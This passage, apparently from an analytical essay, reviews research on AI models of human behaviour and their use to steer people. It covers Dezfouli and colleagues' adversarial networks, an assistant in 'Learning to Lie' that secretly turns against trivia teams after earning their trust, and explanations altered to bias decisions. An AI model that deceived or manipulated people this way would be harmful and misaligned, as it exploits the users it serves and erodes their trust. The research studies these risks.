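Here $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $a^{n}_{t}$ for the action that person n took on trial t, and $\pi^{n}_{t}(a^{n}_{t})$ for the probability that the network had given to that action. An action with a predicted probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, and one with a predicted probability of 0.2 adds 1.61, so the sum falls as the predictions improve. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had proposed such networks because the usual models of choice assume a particular learning process and may fit real behaviour poorly. (This is Kristi Griffiths, not the Griffiths who wrote about human limitations.)

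The adversary was a second neural network. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning against the surrogate, whose parameters they had frozen. For the first task, they tried 18 combinations of training settings, ran each for up to 900,000 steps and kept the adversary that did best over 2,000 simulated games.

They then ran the adversaries on new people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In two of the tasks, the surrogate updated its internal state after each action a person took, and the adversary based its next move on that state. The adversary had already been trained using other people's data, and neither network's parameters changed during play. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency behind the research, described the machine as gaining insights from participants' responses while they played, which is true only in the sense that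 the adversary kept track of what each person had done.

The three tasks gave the adversaries different things to control.

| Task | People who supplied training data | People who faced an adversary | What the adversary set | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Whether each square would pay on each trial | Exactly 25 rewards for each square |
| Pressing or not pressing a key | 770 | 139 | Which shape appeared on each trial | Exactly 10% of shapes called for no press |
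| Trust game | 232 | 209 (selfish) and 155 (fair) | The share of the money it repaid | Repayments of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% |

### Two squares with equal rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had designed the first task for a competition between psychological principles and quantitative models as ways of influencing choices. On each of 100 trials, the participant clicked one of two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tried to get as many clicks as possible on one square, the target. Before each click, it decided whether each square would pay, and the participant then received the result set for the square they chose.

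Each square had to receive 25 rewards over 100 trials, so the adversary couldn't put more rewards on the target square. It could control only when the rewards appeared, and if it held them back for too long, it had to assign them on the last trials. There were still about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to schedule them.

Participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. That 50% baseline does not come from a group of people who received rewards at random. The surrogate had chosen the target 76.4% of the time in simulation, so the adversary was less successful with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from the people whose data trained the surrogate.

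#### How the adversary spent its rewards

Participants never learned what reward the square they didn't click would have given. The adversary could therefore use up the non-target square's rewards on trials when the participant was likely to click the target. The researchers call this "burning" the rewards. To do it well, the adversary had to predict the next click.

In one simulation against the surrogate, the adversary first rewarded the target trial after trial. Once the simulated participant had settled on the target, the adversary began using up the other square's rewards on trials when the participant was unlikely to collect them. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the participant's choices. When the participant strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often until the participant returned to it.

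Another simulated participant kept switching between squares. When it tried the non-target square and got nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary placed a reward on the non-target square for that next trial, just after the participant had left.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning rule that keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it slightly towards each new result. They trained a surrogate on data from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, then trained the adversary on the surrogate, without building in any knowledge of the rule. The adversary steered 73.4% of the real Q-learner's choices to the target. Earlier work that used knowledge of the rule got a similar result, so enough recorded behaviour could replace that knowledge, at least for a learner this simple.

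The adversary used quite different tactics against the Q-learner. In the first half, it gave the target only a few rewards and the other square none, which was enough to keep the Q-learner choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. Towards the end, it used up most of the other square's rewards, while rewarding the target more often to offset any rewards the Q-learner found on the other square.

The researchers then swapped the two adversaries. The one trained on human data drew only 55.2% of the simulated Q-learner's choices to the target, and the one trained on Q-learners drew 58.1% of the human surrogate's. Both had been through a long search, but they lost most of their advantage against a learner that the search hadn't modelled. This is good evidence that the first premise, about modelling, matters separately from computation, though the swap involved only simulated learners. It also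 suggests that people don't learn much like a Q-learner. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) has since questioned other assumptions behind such simple models.

#### A simpler program that did as well

The closest thing to a replication is the competition, whose organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people under the same limit of 25 rewards per square. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They guessed that people like regular patterns and wrote rules that offered one, with no trained model of people in the program.

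At first, the program rewarded every second click on the target. The interval then grew to three, four and then five clicks, and shortened again near the end. If the participant clicked the other square, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The program placed the other square's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give one, or left them for the end.

The 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, about as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. The program beat the best fixed schedule, which ignored what participants did, by about five percentage points. So in this task, a long search against a surrogate did no better than a few rules psychologists had thought up. Because a program can steer people here without superhuman computation, the experiment is weaker evidence for the second premise than it first appears. The winning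 team also made several arbitrary design decisions and thinks a better version could steer people further.

Their result also complicates the idea that looking for patterns protects people, because a program designed around this habit can supply a pattern. Participants who followed the pattern kept confirming that they were right about the target, and rarely checked the other square. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues could not tell whether the attraction came from predictability, a feeling of control or something else, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

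### Provoking mistakes

In the second task, participants saw 350 shapes one at a time. They had to press the space bar for a common "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. The adversary ordered the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible, whether wrong presses or missed ones.

This adversary received only the trial number and how many shapes of each kind had already appeared, with no information about the participant. People who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. That is about 23% more errors, but only about two extra in 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors in either condition, so the averages describe fairly attentive workers. If the adversary caused some people to reach that limit, excluding them would make its effect look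 smaller than it was.

In the training data, people did worse on no-go shapes as the task went on. The adversary used more of these shapes later, when people had built up a habit of pressing and their attention had presumably slipped. It still spread them out, because a dense run would have alerted people, who would then have needed to concentrate only briefly.

This task shows that steering can work without a model of the individual. A single plan, based on the average course of hundreds of people's errors, caused extra mistakes in new participants. The plan relied on people's limited attention, whereas the adversary in the first task relied on what participants believed about the squares. Telling participants about the adversary might have corrected those beliefs, but a similar warning in this task would probably have done less to help people stay alert through 350 shapes.

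### Selfish and fair adversaries

The third task was a trust game of ten rounds between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units and chose how many to send to the trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much of it to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. For training data, the researchers had 232 people play with a trustee that made random repayments. These people generally invested more after a round in which they got a larger share back.

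Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on the same surrogate and changed only the reward. The MAX adversary's reward was its own total earnings. The FAIR adversary received no reward until the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals.

To earn as much as possible, a trustee has to keep as much as it can while repaying enough to encourage the next investment. The MAX adversary began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round, when there were no more investments to encourage. If someone invested only about 4 units in an early round, it sometimes repaid as much as 75%. The investor would then get back 9 of the 12 units and finish the round with 25. If she sent 16 units in a later round and the adversary returned a quarter of the 48, she would finish with 16 units, 4 fewer than if she had sent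 nothing, and the adversary would keep 36.

The FAIR adversary also had to build trust. If the investor sends i units and the trustee repays a share r, the investor ends the round with 20 − i + 3ir and the trustee with 3i(1 − r). These are equal when

$$r = \frac{4i - 20}{6i}$$

To equalise earnings when the investor sends 10 units, the trustee should repay a third of what it receives, which leaves each player with 20. If she sends all 20 units, it should repay half, which leaves each with 30. If she sends fewer than 5, she ends up with more than the trustee even when it repays nothing, so no repayment can equalise the round. The FAIR adversary therefore made high repayments early on to raise investments, and later repaid in proportion to what it received. People who played with it invested more as the game went on.

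The MAX adversary earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the FAIR adversary, and the FAIR adversary ended with the smallest gap between the players' earnings. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the surrogate. The same model of people and the same training method produced exploitation with one reward and fairness with another, which supports treating the system's goal as a separate premise. The FAIR adversary also steered its investors, and neither adversary needed their consent.

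A random trustee is easy to beat, however, because on average it repays half of what it receives. A trustee that kept everything would earn twice as much from each unit, so it would earn more overall than the random one unless investments fell by half or more. Dezfouli and colleagues report no comparison with such a rule. Their result shows that the MAX adversary was profitable, but not how much of its profit depended on modelling people.

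### How far the results reach

All three tasks offered people very few actions. The 484 people in the first task's training data made about 48,000 choices between two squares, enough to train a small network on many examples of most of the common sequences. Most everyday decisions involve more options, and a conversation allows so many moves that the same method might need far more data.

The stakes were also low. Participants received 40 cents, plus a cent for each smiley face in the first task or each unit in the trust game. In the competition, people who faced the winning program and divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents in bonuses, while the others averaged 24.6. Steering therefore cost a typical participant three or four cents, which gave her little reason to investigate. People might be more careful with a large decision, such as buying a house. But much of what they do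 with software, such as clicking on videos, is also quick and nearly free, and the results may apply better to those choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues do not report telling participants that a program might be working against them, and the competition's participants didn't know that the two squares held the same number of rewards. A participant who knew this and had collected 20 rewards from one square could have worked out that it had at most 5 left. The competition's winning program often still had many of the other square's rewards to place in the final trials, and participants willing to explore that late found some of them.

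The researchers fitted one set of parameters to everybody, so two people with the same record of clicks and rewards got the same prediction, however differently they thought. The surrogate could still detect a habit that showed in the record, such as switching between squares. But a hundred clicks give little time to learn what is unusual about a person. In the competition, the size of the winning program's effect implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between participants, so an average of 70% could include a sizeable minority who hardly favoured the target.

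Dezfouli and colleagues made the adversaries' task harder than a real company's in some ways, because steering would otherwise have been trivial. The adversaries had to give equal rewards to the choice they wanted people to avoid, whereas a company can make its preferred option cheaper or put it at the top of the screen. But the adversaries also controlled all the relevant feedback, while a platform competes with friends, rival companies and whatever else its users hear.

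Research on nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented meant to influence it, gives another reason for caution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that a meta-analysis correcting for unpublished failures put the average effect of nudges at only 0.04 standard deviations, while their own program's effect was 1.16. The two figures aren't directly comparable because most nudges don't respond to each click, but they show how much an effect might shrink outside an experiment in which one program sets every reward.

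Each experiment also lasted a single session, and only the participants were learning during it. The experiments didn't test whether people would recognise a fixed adversary's strategy after a few days, or whether an adversary that kept learning would stay ahead of them. There seem to have been no tests of LOLA, ShapeLLM or similar agents on people in 2025 or 2026, and no direct replications of the three experiments, although a limited search could have missed some. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in CSIRO's announcement, while describing its implications as "potentially quite staggering".

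### Steering through advice

Later studies used models of human behaviour to influence people through advice, which is closer to how people normally use AI systems. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students answer trivia questions with an AI assistant. The teams scored points by correctly judging whom to trust in each round. After giving mostly correct answers at first, the assistant secretly began to work against the teams, using a model of how their trust would change. For 12 teams, the assistant used a hand-built cognitive model adapted from earlier research on trust. For the other 13, it used a neural network trained on data from teams.

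Only the attacker with the data-driven model lowered scores by a statistically significant amount, and it did significantly more harm than the attacker with the cognitive model. In the competition, hand-written rules did as well as a trained adversary, but the winning rules rested on a good guess about people. The cognitive model in the trivia game, however, was a worse predictor of trust between team members than the assumption that they trusted everyone equally. The two attackers in that game also had different rewards and planned over different numbers of rounds, so the better model may not explain the whole difference.

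The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had made them lose points. Trivia helped them because they found out after every round who had been right. The same feedback helped the attacker, whose model depended on accurate records of everyone's performance. Many real decisions don't provide such quick feedback, and Musaffar and colleagues expect their attack to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

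In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2024 conference paper, Li and Yin kept the AI's advice the same and changed only the explanation shown with it. In one task, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the AI's prediction and a display of how much features such as age and education had supposedly counted towards it. In other tasks, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic.

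Li and Yin trained models on the decisions of 272 people. The models predicted new decisions with 65 to 79% accuracy, depending on the task. Li and Yin then used them to find explanations that would make a decision the researchers had chosen more likely, while still supporting the AI's recommendation overall. Another 1,189 people saw either these explanations or ones from two standard methods.

When Li and Yin chose explanations to turn people against a particular group, such as women in the income task, decisions became significantly less fair on at least one of two measures in three tasks. The effect on toxicity judgements was marginal. When they instead chose explanations to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, accuracy improved in the same three tasks. The model was wrong about a quarter to a third of decisions, but it was still accurate enough to shift the average in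 either direction.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence for this, because someone may doubt an explanation and still give it a middling score, and few people know what an honest explanation of an AI prediction should look like. The explanations didn't adapt to what a participant had done before. The study therefore supports the claim that a model of people in general can help to influence strangers, but it didn't test whether a system can steer what someone learns over time.

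## How accurately AI systems can model people

Dezfouli and colleagues had to train a separate surrogate for each of their three tasks, using records of hundreds of people doing that task. A general model of people would remove this step and make steering practical in many more situations. Some researchers have tried to build one by training a language model further on records of how people behaved in experiments. Others leave the language model unchanged and put a long description of one person in its prompt.

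How well either method works depends on what the model has to predict. Suppose the designers of the maths program want to know what students do when an easy exercise follows two failures. The model could predict a group average, such as 70% of students carrying on. It could predict differences between individuals, such as one student being more likely to carry on than another. Or it could predict one person's next choice, such as whether a student who failed her second exercise a moment ago will carry on tonight. A model can get the group average right without distinguishing the students who will carry on from those who won't. It can also rank the students correctly and still overestimate everyone's chance of carrying on by 20 percentage points.

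### Training a model on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned (trained further) on a dataset of human choices. Peter Dayan, who ran the steering experiments with Dezfouli and Nock, is a co-author. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people who made about 10.7 million choices in 160 psychological experiments. The researchers wrote out the sessions in plain English, from the instructions to the last choice. In one task, participants learned which trees grow well in two gardens. Each line of the record gives a tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed and the resulting points.

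The fine-tuning left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of their number. The new parameters were adjusted to raise the probability of the choices people had made, and only errors in predicting those choices counted, not errors in predicting other words in the record. This took about five days on one graphics processor, so a company that already had records of its users' behaviour could easily afford to do the same.

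Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, Centaur received the record of that person's session so far and gave a probability for each option. Its score was the average logarithmic penalty per choice, as for Dezfouli and colleagues' surrogates, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, while the cognitive models gave about 57%. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

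The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, however, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, to account for some people learning faster or taking more risks than others.

Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the experiments. Its training data included a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. When other participants did the same task with magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61. In a game with three options, which the training data lacked, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. This second gap is large mainly because the cognitive model's parameters had been fitted to a two-option game. Its score was close to the 1.10 that would result from giving each of the three options an equal chance. On logic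 problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, with no cognitive model to compare.

In all of these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from their earlier choices in the session. It received no information about the person's age, personality or income, which Binz and colleagues identify as a gap in Psych-101. Centaur could therefore detect what was unusual about someone only from their behaviour over the last few minutes.

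### Predicting people and standing in for them

When an adversary practises on a surrogate, no real person is present, so the surrogate must make every choice itself and respond to the consequences, which takes more than predicting a person's next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) calls the first ability generative and the second predictive, and shows that a model can have one without the other.

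Suppose one of two options usually gives a reward in the first 50 trials of a game, and the other usually does in the last 50. A participant chooses the first option until trial 55, then switches to the second for the rest of the game. She repeats her previous choice on 98 of 99 occasions, so a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 98 times. But if this model plays the game itself, it will choose the same option in all 100 trials, even though the better option changes halfway through.

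Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a game of this kind. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama adapted more like the player they were trying to match, which was a standard learning model and not a person.

The second task measured how people explore. People try uncertain options more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better option and found that its own choices did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reported that it explored much as people do, based on its total reward and an estimated tendency to seek information. Its average reward was 54.1, compared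 with 52.8 for human participants. A simulated participant can apparently match people on one measure of behaviour and differ from them on another.

The third task was a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test. A specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the current one.

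These faults would matter most during an adversary's training. If the simulated person never leaves a favourite option, the adversary would learn that it could stop rewarding that option, a tactic that would fail on real people. During a real interaction, the surrogate receives the person's actual choices and has to predict only the next one, which Centaur does well. Centaur may therefore be more useful for predicting someone's choices during an interaction than for training an adversary beforehand.

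### Whether Centaur uses shortcuts

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the instructions that participants received, using the four tasks on which it had performed best. Centaur still predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced them with an order to press J every time. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys that people had pressed, Centaur still did better in two of the four. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had already found that Centaur kept much of its lead when the instructions lacked crucial information.

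Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. The test with false instructions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The participants never received the instruction to press J, so the record shows them pressing other keys too, and a good model would soon stop predicting that they would obey it. The test with only the keys is more convincing, because it leaves almost no information about the task. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full record than with any of the altered ones, so it must also use some of the other information.

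A shortcut can be enough to steer people in a familiar situation. If people tend to repeat their last choice, an adversary can exploit that habit without modelling what they believe about the game. But the shortcut can fail when a few words change the situation. If a researcher tells participants that a program is trying to draw them to the left-hand square, many will probably start to avoid that square, while a model that relies mainly on their past clicks would predict that they carry on as before.

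Other critics object that Centaur does not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning, even in a task designed to reveal how people plan. Yet the same paper gives Centaur a score of 0.51 on that task, compared with 0.588 for a cognitive model based on human data. Good predictions without a theory disappoint psychologists, but they may be enough for somebody who wants to steer people. A shopkeeper, for example, can profit from customers' preference for the middle of three prices without knowing why they prefer it.

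*Centaur: A model without a theory* raises the same objection and also argues that Centaur lacks basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. Only the second objection bears on steering. Steering consists of changing what people experience, and the most interesting tactics may be the ones least like anything in the training data, where Centaur's predictions deserve the least trust.

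Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a reply. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not answered its questions about a critical study by the time the article came out. However, Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz for advising them on how to use and evaluate Centaur.

### Simulating a particular person

A digital twin is a language model that receives one real person's data and answers questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt. The participants also completed surveys, played economic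 games for real money and took part in five experiments from the published literature.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. This is a sensible benchmark because a twin can't be expected to predict answers that the person herself would change. The first version of the study reported that the twins' accuracy was 85% of this figure. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The last column below divides each new result by 79.5%.

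| Source of the answers | Correct answers | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on this scale, so a score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Only the twins' improvement over that baseline reflects information about individuals. Interviews alone took the twins halfway from this baseline to the consistency of people's own answers, and interviews combined with survey answers took them about two-thirds of the way. This is a real gain, and researchers did not have to ask other people the target questions to get it.

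The results were much worse for the economic games, which included the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28, and twins with survey answers and two-hour interviews about participants' lives had an error of 0.29. The interviews and survey answers therefore did not help the model predict how participants would treat a stranger when money was at stake.

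Dezfouli and colleagues trained a profitable adversary for the trust game using a surrogate model of human players, even though the surrogate was a far smaller model. It was trained on data from people playing that game, and it could also use each new person's earlier investments. Records of what people do in a situation may therefore be more useful for steering them than a detailed account of who they are, at least where choices have consequences. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of data directly.

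### High accuracy with low correlation

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each twin used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and was given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including questions about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins'. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing participants were to share an article or apply for a job.

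Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the range, so its accuracy is 0.833. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, calculated for each outcome, measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means none.

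| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and the difference from a model given 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation rose more clearly, but at 0.197 it was still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

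Accuracy can be high while correlation is low. In an invented example, five people rate how much control they feel over their lives, from 1 to 7, and two sets of twins predict their answers.

| Person | Real answer | First set of twins | Second set of twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Eva | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Every twin in the table is wrong by one point, so both sets have an accuracy of 0.833. The first set has a correlation of 0 with the real answers because it doesn't distinguish Anna and Eva, who feel the least control, from Ben and David, who feel the most. The second set has a correlation of 1 because it puts all five people in the right order and adds one point to each answer. The first set gets its accuracy from the group's tendency to answer near the middle.

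Ranking people correctly and predicting their actual values help with different kinds of steering. A company that wants to send an offer to the most receptive tenth of its customers only needs to rank them correctly, so the second set of twins would work perfectly. If it wants to offer each customer the smallest discount she will accept, it needs her actual value, and a constant error of one point could ruin the plan.

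Peng and colleagues' twins also made sizeable errors about group averages. Their average answer differed from the real people's by about 0.35 standard deviations, and a survey of eight to ten people would be roughly as accurate. The twins' estimate is useful when nobody can be surveyed, but a platform with millions of users can measure an average reaction far more precisely by running a test on a small fraction of them.

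### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues compared people with one another on each question. According to them, the first version of Park and colleagues' study compared the answers to different questions within each person, which usually gives a much higher figure. Suppose most people give about 7 to "honesty matters", 4 to "taxes are too high" and 2 to "I enjoy queueing". If a twin answers 7, 4 and 2 for everybody, its answers will correlate strongly with nearly everyone's, although it can't tell any two people apart.

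Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across people and within each person from the same answers. The correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks the result was no better than chance. The within-person correlations were medium to large, so a reader who saw only those could easily think that the twins modelled the individuals well.

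The questions differed as well. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interview and the survey still both covered work, family, religion and politics. They estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no boss. Peng and colleagues asked about newer and narrower topics, such as the use of algorithms in hiring, on which someone's earlier answers may reveal little.

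Researchers trained a standard machine-learning method on the same personal data to check whether the twins' errors came from the language model or from the data. Unlike the twins, this method could also learn from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this method trained on 180 participants. The 500 answers probably lacked most of the information needed to tell people apart on these questions, so a better language model could not have recovered it.

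In a similar comparison by Park and colleagues, the standard method got 72.6% of the survey questions right and the twins got 72.8%. In both studies, language models with personal data did about as well as a conventional method that had the advantage of other people's answers. The studies differ mainly in how much the personal data covered what the researchers asked about. For the argument that humans are weaker learners, this means that a system may model someone well in one respect and hardly at all in another, depending on what she has revealed. Whether more data of the same kind would help is a separate question about interaction history.

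#### Newer models

Better language models have so far improved predictions of individuals less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 set to answer less randomly. Centaur did worse than the GPT models as the basis for twins, though they suggest that its older base model or how they formatted the data may have been responsible.

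Zhang and Ma tested six models released up to 2026, most of them open, on data from the same panel. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and two older versions of DeepSeek were slightly more accurate than the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4. V4-Flash did improve on them at the group level, reproducing 11 of the 16 experimental effects the researchers looked for, such as a bias towards one's own side, while the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7.

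The most encouraging result comes from Park and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the real people. By contrast, Park and colleagues' twins that were given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a generic simulation on 64%. The newer model may explain only part of this difference, because the questions and the personal data also differed between the studies. The newer model did not solve the problem of the economic games.

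### Errors that would hinder steering

Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out over many people, systematic errors in a model of human behaviour push a plan in the wrong direction every time. When the aim is to steer people, the most serious systematic error is probably that simulated people behave too rationally, because many tactics work by exploiting people's mistakes.

Zhang and Ma give examples of models not behaving as people do. When people estimate how many countries there are in Africa, a number they have just seen tends to pull their estimate towards it. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases. In a scenario designed to show that people would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from acting, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. Among the twins of five models, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. In another task, participants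 bet repeatedly on uncertain outcomes, and the best strategy was to pick the likelier outcome every time. All the models did this, compared with 30% of people.

An adversary that practised on such twins would not learn to use misleading numbers or appeals to inaction, because neither would work on them. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more likely than real people to choose what they watched online in order to influence later recommendations. A recommender trained against these twins would overestimate how often its users do this.

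The twins did reproduce some well-known biases. People tend to stay with whichever option applies if they do nothing. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect of this kind in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. A system could still use a bias described in its training data, much as the winners of the choice competition built a program around a guess about patterns. Excessive rationality therefore hinders the search for new tactics more than the use of familiar ones.

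More personal data does not correct this error either. Park and colleagues measured how far the twins leaned towards the choices that would earn the most money in the economic games, and interview and survey data made no measurable difference. Fine-tuning a smaller open model on other participants' answers produced twins that were too generous instead of selfish.

Simulated people also vary less than real people. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller spread than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread was 70% of the real one when twins had only demographic facts, and 87% when they had interviews and survey answers. Suppose the highest prices people would pay for a product follow a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20. If the twins' spread is 70% of that, a seller who relies on them will expect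 about 8% of customers to refuse a price of $80, when 16% will. This error matters a great deal if a plan depends on unusual people or if each refusal does serious harm, but it hardly matters to someone who sends everybody the same message and needs only a majority.

In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, even the best-informed twins typically responded almost five times as strongly as people did, and would therefore make almost any tactic seem powerful. But the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.92, so the twins ranked the effects largely correctly. An adversary that only has to choose the best of several tactics can use badly exaggerated estimates if the ranking holds, though five experiments are too few to be confident that it does.

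A developer with some real data can easily correct certain errors. Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to personality questions using the answers of some of the real participants. This almost eliminated the errors in average scores, but it barely improved the correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers on each question. Platforms that already have data on their users' behaviour could correct group averages in a similar way, but they would still have trouble telling individuals apart.

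Peng and colleagues' twins also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their human counterparts did and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A system that relied on the twins would underestimate how much people object to the kind of personal targeting often needed to steer them, which could mislead a company about how people view it.

Some groups may be harder to steer accurately than others. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between educational groups was 6.9 percentage points for twins given only demographic facts, and 2.7 points for twins given interviews and survey answers. The 2.7-point gap was no larger than the difference in how consistently the groups answered the same questions two weeks apart. A poor model of someone doesn't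 necessarily protect her, because a system that treats her as a typical member of her group may still try to steer her, and its mistakes could make her miss a suitable offer or expose her to a harmful one.

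## What more computation buys

The argument's second premise is that an AI system can use far more computation for each decision than a person can. The extra computation increases the system's influence on people only if it leads to a more effective message, offer or series of moves. The system can search for one when it makes the decision, by generating many candidates and sending the one that a surrogate model rates highest. Its developers can also do the search in advance, by training the system on simulated exchanges until its first attempt is usually good.

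### Choosing the best of many replies

People do the first kind of search on a small scale. Someone writing a difficult email may try three openings and imagine how the recipient would react to each. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated version on people. British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which gave each person a little over a minute per turn to read, think and type.

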